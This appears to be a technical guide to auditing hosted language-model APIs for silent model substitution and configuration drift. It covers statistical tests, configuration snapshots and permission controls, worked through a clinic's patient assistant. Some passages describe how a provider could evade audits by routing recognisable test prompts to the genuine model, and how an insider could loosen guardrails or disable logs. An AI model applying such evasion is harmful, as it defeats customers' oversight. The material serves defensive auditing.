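In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a test that needs only the text of a model's answers. In their main experiments, they gave each model 25 short Wikipedia extracts and collected ten continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long.

The test compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where their tokens match. Its statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), adds the average count for pairs within the baseline to the average for pairs within the new sample, then subtracts twice the average for pairs with one answer from each. Suppose two baseline answers match at ten positions on average, two new answers also match at ten, and a baseline answer and a new answer match at seven. The statistic is 10 + 10 − 14 = 6. If the model hadn't changed, it would be close to zero.

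At a 5% significance level, the test had a median power of 77.4% against copies of five open-weight models that Gao and colleagues had quantised or watermarked (modified so that their text contains a hidden statistical pattern that identifies it later). It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were about programming and the test prompts were not.

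Cai and colleagues got much worse results when they used this test to look for 8-bit copies. For smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the 8-bit copy. For larger models, it did no better than chance when the copy supplied only one answer in five. A host that saved money by using an 8-bit copy for a fraction of its traffic could easily pass.

### Comparing answers with a local copy

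For open-weight models, the customer can run an authentic copy and use it as the reference. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, propose the following procedure:

1. Send a prompt once to the API and 100 times to the local copy.
2. Score every answer by how surprising its words are to the local model. At each position, the local model ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer.
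3. Find where the API's score falls among the 100 local scores. If it is higher than 37 of them, its rank is 0.37. A random number breaks ties.
4. Repeat this for 100 prompts.

If both models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local ones, so the 100 ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are:

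ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest rank. If the ranks cluster near 1, the API's model often outputs words to which the authentic model assigns low probability.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to a substitute model from none to all, and averaged each test's power (the probability of detecting a substitution) over that range. For a 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B, their test averaged 0.39, while the MMD test averaged 0.21 with the same number of API requests. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral models. Hidden jailbreak instructions were much easier to detect, with average power between 0.86 and 0.90.

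This test sends each prompt to the API only once, and the prompts can be ordinary user questions, so a provider would find the test hard to recognise. But customers can't use it for Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's closed models, because they can't run those models themselves.

### Comparing features of the text

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured simple features of each text, such as its word count or how positive it sounded. They compared these features with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For example, if 40% of the March texts have at most 150 words but 55% of the September texts do, the two cumulative distributions differ by 15 percentage points at 150 words. The test statistic is the largest such difference at any word count.

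Word count detected changes better than most of the more complicated features. Each test compared two samples that mixed texts from two older OpenAI models in slightly different proportions. With 11,000 texts per sample, word count detected a 3% difference in the mixture 97% of the time but never detected a 2% difference. With 22,000, it detected the 2% difference 84% of the time. One sample of 22,000 texts came to 6.2 million tokens, so daily checks this way would be expensive.

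The method also detected a line that the researchers had added to Llama 3 70B's instructions. In it, they called the model "the darkest and saddest LLM ever" but instructed it to ignore this. The average sentiment of 3,000 book reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, although individual reviews looked normal. A similar line calling the model the "brightest and happiest" also lowered the average, to 0.48.

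### Tracking the first token's probabilities

Some APIs can return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely tokens. These give much more information than the chosen token alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a test that sends the letter "x", requests one token and records the log probabilities. Each sample consists of ten such requests, and the test averages the values for each token. It then compares two samples by taking the mean absolute difference between their averages.

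| Token | Average in March | Average in September | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.20 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| Second | −2.10 | −1.90 | 0.20 |
| Third | −3.40 | −3.35 | 0.05 |

In this invented example, the statistic is 0.10. A permutation test then shows whether that is more than the service's usual fluctuation.

The same researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how sensitive such tests are. It makes 58 altered copies of an open-weight model, for example by fine-tuning it on between one and 512 conversations, adding random noise to its weights or deleting some of them. They applied it to five small models and scored each test by the probability that a changed copy would get a higher statistic than an unchanged one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

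Log probability tracking scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a quiz of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for model equality testing. Log probability tracking often detected fine-tuning on a single conversation. All three tests were worse at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the model.

At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly sampling for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $332 with the quiz and $146 with model equality testing. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so a sample of ten takes ten hours to collect.

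The main obstacle is access to log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned. Cai and colleagues report that in March 2025 OpenAI returned the top 20 log probabilities, while Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock returned none.

### Finding prompts that sit on the border

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that gets similar sensitivity from text alone. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the response.

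At temperature zero, if one first token is clearly the most likely, the model returns it every time, so a small change to the model's weights usually has no visible effect. If two tokens are tied for most likely, small fluctuations in the serving stack determine which one is returned, and both appear over repeated requests. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie and make one of them disappear. Chauvin and colleagues proved that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for detecting a small change falls to zero on ordinary prompts, but grows without limit for almost any such change when the top tokens are tied.

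The customer sends many short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer, which are called border inputs. The customer then sends five border inputs 50 times each to build a baseline. To check for a change later, the customer sends each of the five three more times and compares the token frequencies with the baseline.

When two tokens are equally likely, three new answers to one prompt will all be the same 25% of the time (2 × (½)³), even if nothing has changed. A customer who raised an alarm whenever a token went missing would have frequent false alarms. The test therefore averages the differences over all five prompts.

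On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best version of model equality testing scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. The claim that B3IT costs a thirtieth as much as the alternatives is based on this comparison and applies only to methods that work from text alone. Where log probabilities are available, ten requests an hour would cost about $1.40 a year at the same prices.

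B3IT doesn't work on every endpoint. The researchers searched 131 inexpensive endpoints and found border inputs on 78% of them. They couldn't use the method on two of OpenAI's open-weight models because Bedrock hid the reasoning, which contains the first tokens the model writes. Customers also can't use it on GPT-6 Astra because they can't set the model's temperature. Border inputs are specific to a model, so a customer may have to find new ones after each change.

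### Testing the same API again and again

If the clinic tests an unchanged model every day at a 5% significance level, it should expect about 18 false alarms a year. A stricter level reduces false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses e-values to combine evidence from successive tests. An e-value works like the winnings from a fair bet that the model has changed. If the model hasn't changed, the chance that a $1 stake ever grows to $20 is at most 5%, however long the betting continues. The customer can therefore test as often as it likes and raise an alarm when the combined e-value passes 20.

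Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests at a time and turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In trials on the researchers' own server, it detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and an 8-bit copy of the model at the next check. Detecting a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses even simpler prompts, which ask the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so their choices help to identify them. A test with five such prompts and 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and detected most substitutions among 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It can also estimate which model has replaced the original. But small changes to the settings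 sometimes triggered an alarm even when the model was the same.

The table compares the methods as their developers ran them.

| Method | What it compares | API requests per sample | Special requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Whole answers, token by token | 250 | None |
| Rank-based uniformity test | How surprising each answer is to an authentic copy | 100 | The model's weights and a machine to run them |
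| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Word count, sentiment and other features | 3,000 to 22,000 | None |
| Log probability tracking | Probabilities of the first token | 10 | An API that returns log probabilities |
| B3IT | First tokens for nearly tied prompts | 15 | Temperature at or near zero |
| Stability Monitor | Meaning of short answers | 800 | None |
| Finite-choice prompts | Choices from a short list | 250 | None |

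For a closed model that returns only text and has a fixed temperature, the finite-choice prompts seem the most practical option. The clinic can collect the baseline itself on the day it approves the model.

### What the tests found on live APIs

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine hosts and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta published. All four of Perplexity's endpoints and three of Amazon Bedrock's four failed, while Azure's passed. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each test cost less than $1. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded the host Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the team did not share the results with any host before publication.

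Zhu and colleagues found significant differences in a small Llama model at Nebius and Novita, but not in a Gemma model at Nebius. At a third host, the MMD test flagged a Mistral model every time, while the rank-based test usually did not. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the MMD test flagged the model only 21% of the time.

The hourly monitoring in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* suggests that closed models are more stable than open-weight ones. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no suspected changes, while Azure's four had two, including one for GPT-4o. The study counted only large, sudden shifts, so it could have missed smaller or gradual changes.

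Outside confirmation of a suspected change is rare. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect from a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to one with 14 billion. Leshin and colleagues detected a change at the host Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. They also found that during November 2025 the open-weight model Kimi K2 was completely stable on the service of its developer, Moonshot, but triggered an alarm in almost every check at DeepInfra.

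The largest differences came from unofficial resellers, which sell access to closed models in countries where the developers don't offer it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints at three of these services, and 11 failed a test of the model's identity. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through the resellers. These services are much riskier than the major clouds, so their failure rate is weak evidence about Azure, Bedrock or Google Cloud.

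### Faults that affect only some requests

The tests work best when a change affects every answer. In Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, only 0.8% of requests to one model went to the wrong servers at first. If each request had independently had a 0.8% chance of misrouting, the chance that 100 test requests would include at least one misrouted request is

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

The clinic would need to send about 370 requests to raise that chance to 95%. Even then, it might not notice the misrouting, because a misrouted request can still get a good answer, and one strange answer among hundreds barely affects an average.

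With sticky routing, the calculation overstates the clinic's chance of encountering the fault. If the router keeps all 100 requests on the server type it chose for the first one, that chance is only 0.8%. It would help to send the requests in separate sessions, at different times, and from the same accounts and regions as real traffic. The clinic should also look into complaints from individual users, even when its own tests find no fault.

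### What a statistical test can't show

A provider that wanted to hide a change could treat test requests differently. Cai and colleagues describe how it could recognise well-known benchmark questions, send them to the genuine model and send everything else to a cheaper one. Tests that repeatedly send the letter "x" are also easy to spot. There is no evidence that the major clouds do this, and a provider caught doing it would damage its reputation. Customers can reduce the risk by keeping their test prompts private and including some that resemble ordinary traffic.

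Providers can also make testing harder without meaning to. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, but not for those made through its own API. This made one-token tests more expensive on OpenRouter.

Stronger proof requires the provider's cooperation. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that can certify which software and weights it is running. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model inside one and found that, under heavy load, it processed about 3% less text per second than it did outside one. The provider would have to offer this certification, and the customer would need a trustworthy record of what the weights should be.

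Detecting a change also doesn't show what caused it or whether it matters. One of the suspected changes in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* left the probabilities the same and altered only the text of the tokens, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between their distance measure and the difference in models' scores on programming tasks. Some pairs of endpoints scored about equally badly but were far apart on that measure because they made different mistakes.

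Zhang and colleagues found that resellers' answers to harmful requests were sometimes less harmful than those from the official API and sometimes nearly twice as harmful. A test that only detects whether answers differ would not have distinguished between these cases.

These tests can also miss a safety problem. If an engineer loosens the clinic's guardrail, the model will still respond to "x" with the same probabilities and pick the same colours, because none of those prompts triggers the filter.

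### Building a behavioural test of safety

A behavioural test measures what the clinic cares about, such as how often the assistant gives dangerous advice. The questions should cover each important risk separately: self-harm, medicine doses, other patients' data, and letters with hidden instructions. The test also needs harmless questions that sound risky, such as how to store a strong painkiller safely, to measure how often the assistant refuses when it should answer.

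The sample size calculation applies to each topic as well as to the whole test. Detecting a rise in harmful answers from 2% to 4% in each of four topics would take about 4,560 questions in total. The clinic could settle for detecting a rise from 2% to 10%, which takes about 135 questions per topic. It should make that choice before seeing the results and write down how large a change would make it stop using the system.

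*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) builds such a tolerance into the statistics. The auditor chooses a behaviour, scores each answer for it, and sets how much change is acceptable. The test then collects answers in batches until there is enough evidence that the change exceeds that limit. Like the e-value method, it controls the false alarm rate even if the auditor checks the result after every batch. It may detect a large change with far fewer questions than a fixed sample would need.

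The clinic should send the questions through its whole application, with the same guardrail, system prompt and reasoning setting that patients get. It should also send some directly to the deployment, so that it can tell a change in the model from a change in its own software.

The scoring has to stay consistent too. If the clinic calls an LLM judge through an alias, the model behind that alias could change and make an unchanged assistant look more or less safe. To guard against this, the clinic can pin the judge's version and have it rescore the saved baseline answers each time. If those scores have moved, the judge has changed. A clinician should also check a sample without knowing which answers are new.

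The clinic could run a cheap statistical test every day and the full safety test whenever the daily test raises an alarm, a provider announces a change or someone edits the settings. It should also run the safety test at regular intervals, because a weaker filter may not trigger any of these warnings. The clinic should store the results with that day's configuration snapshot.

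## What goes into a configuration snapshot, and how is it compared?

A configuration snapshot records every setting the customer can change or read, such as the exact model version, the regions where it may run, the guardrail's contents, the system prompt and the options in each request. A script collects these values on a schedule, puts them in a standard order and compares them with the approved baseline. This catches edits to the customer's own settings, as well as many model replacements. It doesn't catch changes inside the serving stack, because the provider doesn't report what runs there.

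### Finding every deployment first

A script checks only the deployments on its list. On Azure, customers can query a resource for all its deployments and their model versions. When the clinic's engineer created "patient-help-2" in a new resource, a script that queried only the old one would have kept reporting no drift. The script should first list the account's resources, then the deployments in each.

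Other model names are scattered through application code. TecAdmin suggests searching repositories, configuration files and scheduled scripts for them, but warns that a repository search misses environment files, secrets managers (stores for passwords and keys) and the variables of automated build systems.

Anthropic's customers can also check their snapshots against their usage. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes an export from the Claude Console, the company's administration website, that breaks down usage by API key and model. If a model appears in the export but not in any snapshot, the clinic has an application that nobody registered.

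### Which fields to record

| Field | Why it belongs in the snapshot |
|---|---|
| Model ID and the version behind it | The same ID can lead to a different model a month later |
| Upgrade policy | It determines whether the host will change the version by itself |
| Deployment type and region | They set the processing scope and limit which versions are available |
| Allowed destinations | Some lists of regions grow while the setting keeps its name |
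| API version and beta headers | They affect which parameters the service accepts and how fallback works |
| Guardrail ID, version and full contents | Someone can loosen a guardrail without renaming it |
| Sampling and reasoning settings, including defaults | The provider can change a default |
| Fallback models, in order | They answer requests that the main model declines |
| Hash of the system prompt | A small edit can remove a safety rule |
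| Tool definitions | They determine what an agent can do |
| Logging and retention | They determine what a reviewer can reconstruct and how long the host keeps patients' text |
| Permissions | They show who could have changed everything else |
| Software library versions | A library can choose the API version, the region or the prompt's format |
| Retirement date | It gives warning of the next forced change |

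A snapshot needs to include the model's name as well as its version, because an automatic upgrade can change both. According to Microsoft, when two versions of GPT-4o retired on 31 March 2026, Azure moved their Standard deployments to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had not been available as a Standard deployment anywhere before that day, so a clinic that checked the list of available Standard models in February would not have found the model it was using in April.

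Alongside the model, the snapshot should record the `spilloverDeploymentName` field from Azure's deployment record. According to Microsoft's *Deployments*, this field names a second deployment that serves requests when the first has reached its throughput limit. The second deployment has its own version and guardrail, so the snapshot should include its settings too. Otherwise, the clinic might check only the first deployment.

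An application can depend on a default value that appears nowhere in its code. In 2025 Anthropic changed the default for top-p, the probability threshold in its sampling code, from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models. Applications that had never set top-p got the new value without any change to their own code. A snapshot should therefore record a missing parameter as "not sent", along with the provider's documented default on the snapshot date.

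Libraries also supply defaults. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* announced on 21 October 2026 that new versions of its libraries, including version 2.0.0 for Python, send the API version 2026-10-21 by default. An engineer who updates the library can therefore change the API version without editing the application. Under the new version, any request that sets `temperature`, `top_p` or `top_k` fails, according to Anthropic's *API versions*. On Bedrock, Claude models older than 4.7 must use the previous API version, so a clinic that runs both older and newer models needs two approved API versions in its baseline.

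A library can even set the region. Before version 1.0, released in August 2026, the Bedrock client in Anthropic's Python library defaulted to `us-east-1`, in Northern Virginia, if the customer hadn't configured a region. The newer client raises an error instead, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. With the older one, a European clinic that forgot the setting could have sent its letters to Virginia, although that region appeared in none of its own files.

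For long texts such as the system prompt, the snapshot can hold a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and moving one comma changes it completely. A hash shows that the prompt has changed but not how, so the clinic also has to keep each version of the text.

### Where to read the settings

The table shows where a script can find the settings that the host or developer reports, as of late 2026. The rest, such as the system prompt and library versions, come from the customer's own files on every platform.

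| Setting | Azure | Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | `model.name` and `model.version`, from the deployments query | The ID in the request; for a profile, `GetInferenceProfile` lists the model behind it | `id`, from the Models API |
| Upgrade policy | `versionUpgradeOption`, from the deployments query | None | None |
| Where the model may run | `sku.name` and the resource's region | `models`, from `GetInferenceProfile` | `inference_geo`, where the customer sets it |
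| Guardrail | `raiPolicyName`, then a separate query for the contents | `GetGuardrail`, with a version number | None to configure |
| Permitted fallback models | None | None | `allowed_fallback_models`, from the beta Models API |
| Retirement date | `deprecation.inference`, from Azure's Models API | `endOfLifeTime`, from `GetFoundationModel` | `retires_at`, from the Models API |
| Time of the last edit | `systemData`, for the deployment | `updatedAt`, for the guardrail | None |

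On Azure, one query returns most of what the clinic needs, but the result depends on the query's API version. Microsoft added `sku` and `versionUpgradeOption` to the deployment record in version 2023-05-01. A script that uses an older version would not receive either field, and its output would look the same as if nobody had chosen an upgrade policy. The snapshot should therefore record the API version used.

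On Bedrock, the script has to send `GetInferenceProfile` from the region the application calls, because the destinations can depend on that region. The `models` field in the response lists Amazon Resource Names, which AWS says customers can use to identify each destination region.

For each content filter in a guardrail, AWS's *GetGuardrail* returns a strength, an action and an on/off value, with separate entries for prompts and answers. The script should keep all of them. A filter might have a high strength for answers while `outputEnabled` is false, so a snapshot that stored only strengths would make the guardrail look stricter than it is.

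Anthropic's Models API accepts an alias and returns the full model ID. A script that requests `claude-haiku-4-5` can therefore record both that alias and the full ID, `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001`. Anthropic's *Get a Model* also lists the model's lifecycle stage, retirement date and capabilities, such as the reasoning settings it accepts.

### Reading retirement dates correctly

Microsoft uses "Deprecated" for two stages. In its documentation and portal, a deprecated model still works for existing customers. In the API, that stage is called `Deprecating`, and `Deprecated` means that the model has retired and requests to it fail. A script that used the API's `Deprecated` status as an early warning would therefore send its alert after the model had retired. Microsoft advises customers to check the date as well, because the status can lag behind it.

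When Microsoft makes a model generally available, it normally sets the retirement date 18 months ahead. It chooses the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, so for more than a year the clinic can know its model's retirement date without knowing the replacement.

Anthropic's documentation gives most active models a "not sooner than" date, which is the earliest they might be retired. The date for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 15 October 2026, yet the model was still active in December. Anthropic emails active users of its own API about a retirement but tells customers on cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them rather than wait for an email.

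For Bedrock, AWS's *FoundationModelLifecycle* lists separate times for when a model becomes legacy, when customers should start to expect higher prices, and when the model stops being available. With all three in the snapshot, the clinic can warn its finance department as well as its engineers. AWS's *Model lifecycle* describes a newer policy for models launched since 7 September 2026, with the notice period on each model's card, so the clinic should save the card too.

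### What no customer can read

Customers can't query the provider's routing rules, sampling code or classifier thresholds, or find out which chip ran a request. Microsoft promises that a generally available model's weights are fixed and that security patches to its runtime don't affect outputs, but customers have no field they can use to check this.

A provider can announce a change to sampling that doesn't alter the configuration snapshot. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic announced that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 carries its watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, on certain platforms. Anthropic's sample response from the Models API has no field for the watermark, so customers had to learn about it from the release notes.

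A person can see some settings that a script may not be able to read. For example, administrators have been able to turn off web fetch, a tool that lets Claude read web pages, in the Claude Console since October 2026. The clinic can have someone copy such settings into a dated file. It should also list the unreadable parts as "unknown" in every snapshot, so that nobody takes a match with the baseline as proof that the whole service is unchanged.

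### Declared, reported and observed values

A snapshot is easier to interpret if it labels each value as declared, reported or observed. Declared values come from the customer's own files, reported values from querying the cloud, and observed values from responses to real requests.

The application should save the model name from each response, where the host includes one, because this observed value can differ from the one declared in the code. For example, from 19 November 2026, Databricks, a data company that also hosts other developers' models, redirected requests for Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash at the same price. A customer's code would still have declared 3.6, and the bill would not have revealed the change.

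When the values disagree, the pattern suggests where to look.

| What disagrees | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| Declared and reported | Someone edited the setting in the cloud's website, the host upgraded the model, or nobody applied the latest file |
| Reported and observed | A redirect, a fallback model, or an application that calls another deployment |
| Nothing, but the answers have changed | The serving stack, an unrecorded setting or chance |

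A snapshot should record observed values as counts, because fallback may affect only a few requests. If a fallback model answered 30 of the day's 10,000 requests, a single sampled response would almost certainly not show it.

Responses can also show a change of credentials. Since August 2026, Anthropic's API has returned an `anthropic-workspace-id` header that identifies the workspace that the request's API key belongs to. If an engineer replaces the clinic's key with one from a test workspace, the new ID will appear in the logs even though the model name is the same.

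### From raw settings to an alert

1. **Collect.** The script runs each query with a read-only account and records the time. If a query fails, it stores the error. `GetGuardrail` can fail because the account lacks permission or has sent too many requests, and an empty entry would look like a deleted guardrail. The script then reads the Azure deployment a second time and compares the `etag`, a code that changes with the record. A new `etag` means that someone edited the deployment during collection, so the script should start again.
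2. **Remove harmless fields.** Timestamps, the `etag` and similar fields go into a separate part of the file. The script doesn't compare them, but an investigator may need them later.
3. **Sort.** Field names go into alphabetical order, as do lists whose order has no effect, such as regions. Fallback models stay in their original order because the API tries them one after another. Missing values always take the same form.
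4. **Hash.** The script calculates one hash for everything it compares. If this matches the baseline's hash, the settings are the same and the comparison can stop.
5. **Store.** The file goes into storage that allows nobody to overwrite or delete it for a fixed period. This storage should be in an account that the engineers who change the settings don't control. Including the previous snapshot's hash in each new file makes later tampering easier to detect.
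6. **Compare.** The script compares the new snapshot with the approved baseline, field by field. If it used yesterday's snapshot instead, it would report an unapproved change once and then treat it as normal.
7. **Rank.** A new model version, a looser filter or a wider processing scope is serious. A new library version needs a look. Extra capacity can go into a weekly list.
8. **Alert.** Serious differences go at once to a named person who can stop the application.

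When removing harmless fields, it is safer to list the fields to ignore than the fields to keep. Any new settings that the provider introduces will then appear in the comparison, whereas a list of fields to keep would discard them.

This approach occasionally raises a false alarm. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Get a Model* listed seven main fields for each model, and by late November it listed 11. During October, Anthropic also added entries under `capabilities` for web search and two reasoning settings. Snapshots of an unchanged model would have shown all of these additions as differences. A reviewer could check them against the release notes once and then add them to the baseline.

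The ranking rules also have to differ by host, because changing a filter from Low to Medium loosens it on Azure but tightens it on Bedrock.

### A worked example

The clinic takes its first snapshot of the Azure deployment "patient-help" on 5 November 2026. The record below is invented and uses shortened hashes. It appears before sorting because that order is easier to read.

```json
{
  "compared": {
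    "deployment": "patient-help",
    "model": {"name": "example-chat", "version": "A", "retires": "2026-12-01"},
    "upgrade_policy": null,
    "sku": {"name": "DataZoneStandard", "capacity": 50},
    "region": "swedencentral",
    "destinations_sha256": "c41e...",
    "api_version": "2024-10-21",
    "guardrail": {
      "name": "clinic-strict",
      "self_harm": {"questions": "Medium", "answers": "Low"},
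      "indirect_attacks": "Block"
    },
    "request": {"temperature": "not sent", "reasoning_effort": "medium"},
    "system_prompt_sha256": "5d1f...",
    "tools_sha256": "a07c...",
    "log_retention_days": 90,
    "editors": ["clinic-ops"],
    "libraries": {"llm-client": "4.1.0"}
  },
  "not_compared": {
    "taken_at": "2026-11-05T02:00:00Z",
    "management_api_version": "2025-06-01",
    "etag": "7a1"
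  }
}
```

The `destinations_sha256` value is the hash of a saved copy of Microsoft's list of countries in the EU data zone.

On 5 December the script takes another snapshot. The overall hash no longer matches, so it compares the fields and finds four differences.

| Field | 5 November | 5 December | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sku.capacity` | 50 | 80 | Harmless |
| `model.version` | A | C | Serious |
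| `model.retires` | 2026-12-01 | 2028-02-01 | Part of the version change |
| `guardrail.self_harm.answers` | Low | Medium | Serious |

The capacity change lets the deployment handle more traffic without affecting the model or its filters, so the clinic can accept it and update the baseline.

Azure moved the clinic's deployment to version C when version A retired on 1 December, because the clinic had never chosen an upgrade policy. The November record already showed a null upgrade policy and a retirement date 26 days away. The script should raise an alert for that combination even when nothing differs from the baseline.

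The guardrail is still named `clinic-strict`, but someone has loosened its filter on answers. A snapshot that stored only `raiPolicyName` would not have recorded the change. The assistant may now give patients advice on extreme diets that the old filter would have blocked, and it is using a model that the clinic never tested with either filter.

The clinic can restore the guardrail at once, but it can't go back to version A. It has to run its behavioural test on version C and take the assistant offline if the results are poor. By then, patients may have used version C for four days and the looser filter for up to a month. With daily snapshots, the clinic would have found each change within a day.

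### Tools that find drift, and tools that undo it

Infrastructure-as-code tools such as Terraform and Pulumi apply settings from text files to the customer's account. Pulumi's *getDeployment* (2026) describes a function that reads a live Azure deployment, so a script can compare the deployment with the file. Anthropic's `ant apply` has managed agents and their environments this way since September 2026. It prints its planned changes for approval and writes a lockfile so that later runs update the same agents rather than create new ones.

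These tools can protect only what the file specifies. The model version is optional in an Azure deployment file, and if it is omitted, Microsoft assigns a default that may change when a new version appears. An engineer who ran the same file in March and October could create two deployments with different model versions, and the file wouldn't record either version.

The comparison also depends on which copy of a setting a tool reads. Pulumi lists the guardrail's resource name as the only argument of its function for Bedrock guardrails, so users can't request a numbered version. A clinic that relied on such a function might compare its baseline with a colleague's draft.

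Cloud inventory tools search an account for resources and check them against rules. Turbot sells one that covers both Bedrock and Azure. Turbot's *Resource Type* lists numbered guardrail versions separately from the draft, which avoids confusing the two.

For Azure, Turbot's *Policy* describes a rule that compares a deployment's model version with the version the customer requires. In its default mode, "Skip", the rule does nothing. "Check" mode raises an alarm when the versions differ, and "Enforce" mode also changes the deployment back to the required version.

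Enforcement can conflict with Azure's automatic upgrades. If the clinic requires version A but its deployment follows the default version, Azure will upgrade the deployment to B and the tool will change it back to A. Turbot warns that the two processes will keep undoing each other's changes. Patients could get answers from A or B depending on which process ran last, and a snapshot might record either version.

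The tool's repair doesn't remove the cause of the drift, because it leaves the upgrade policy in place. Turbot's *Action* explains that the program reads the whole deployment, changes only the version, and writes everything else back unchanged. Customers who want strict pinning have to set `NoAutoUpgrade` themselves, and even then the deployment will return errors once version A retires. "Check" may suit the clinic better, because a person can then decide whether to go back to the old version or test the new one.

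### When the record is incomplete or wrong

A script can avoid reading the draft of a Bedrock guardrail by mistake if it takes the version number from the application's configuration and includes it in the `GetGuardrail` request. The response's `version` field contains either a number or `DRAFT`. The script should treat `DRAFT` as an error unless the application calls the draft.

Comparing snapshots misses any change that is reversed before the next snapshot. An engineer investigating a complaint might switch "patient-help" to Microsoft's default guardrail at 10 a.m. and switch it back at 4 p.m. If the script runs at 2 a.m., it will find the approved settings on both days. Azure's `systemData` records when the latest edit was made and which identity made it, so a new time with unchanged settings is a reason to investigate.

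That field holds only the most recent edit to the deployment, though, and a change inside the guardrail may not affect it. The cloud's log of administrative actions is a better source for changes made between snapshots. Besides running the script daily, the clinic can run it whenever someone edits a deployment or releases new code.

A baseline also needs the test results that justified its approval, and the provider may later close the tool that stores them. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on 3 June 2026 that it would close its Evals platform, where customers could run tests and view the results. It made existing evaluations read-only on 31 October and scheduled the dashboard and API to shut down on 30 November. A baseline that only linked to a result there would lose that evidence when the platform shut down.

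OpenAI set the same closing date for reusable prompt objects, which let an application refer to stored instructions by an ID. After that date, a reviewer could not recover the instructions from a snapshot that held only the ID. OpenAI recommends moving the text into the application's code, where the clinic can keep every version.

For evaluations, OpenAI recommends Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool whose configuration file can be stored with the application's code. The file preserves the questions and scoring rules, so the clinic can repeat the test, but not on a model that has been retired. The clinic has to store the original answers and scores itself and record which versions of the model and the judge produced them.

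## Who may change the settings, and how are changes reviewed?

Anyone with permission to edit a deployment, a guardrail, a system prompt or a gateway can change how an assistant behaves. An organisation can give those permissions to very few accounts, have the cloud platform block certain settings, and require a second person to approve changes that affect safety. These measures don't stop the provider's own changes, so the organisation also has to decide how to respond to them and whether to pin its model versions.

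### What someone with the wrong permissions can do

Most configuration drift is accidental, but a disgruntled employee, or an intruder with an administrator's password, can change the same settings on purpose.

| Deliberate change | Possible effect | Where the clinic could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Loosen or detach a guardrail | Patients get answers that the filter used to block | The guardrail's contents in the next configuration snapshot |
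| Switch off logging | Nobody can reconstruct what the assistant told patients | A gap in the logs |
| Redirect traffic | An untested model answers, or an outsider reads the questions | The model name in responses, or fewer requests on the host's bill |
| Edit the system prompt | The assistant loses a safety rule | The prompt's hash |
| Give another account editing rights | The intruder can come back later | The list of editors |

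Switching off the logs should trigger an immediate alert to someone outside the team that runs the assistant, because an intruder who does this first can hide everything that follows. On AWS, a company can log administrative actions across the whole organisation in a log that individual accounts can't edit or delete. Azure keeps its log of these actions for 90 days, so investigating an older change requires an exported copy.

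### Grok's altered instructions

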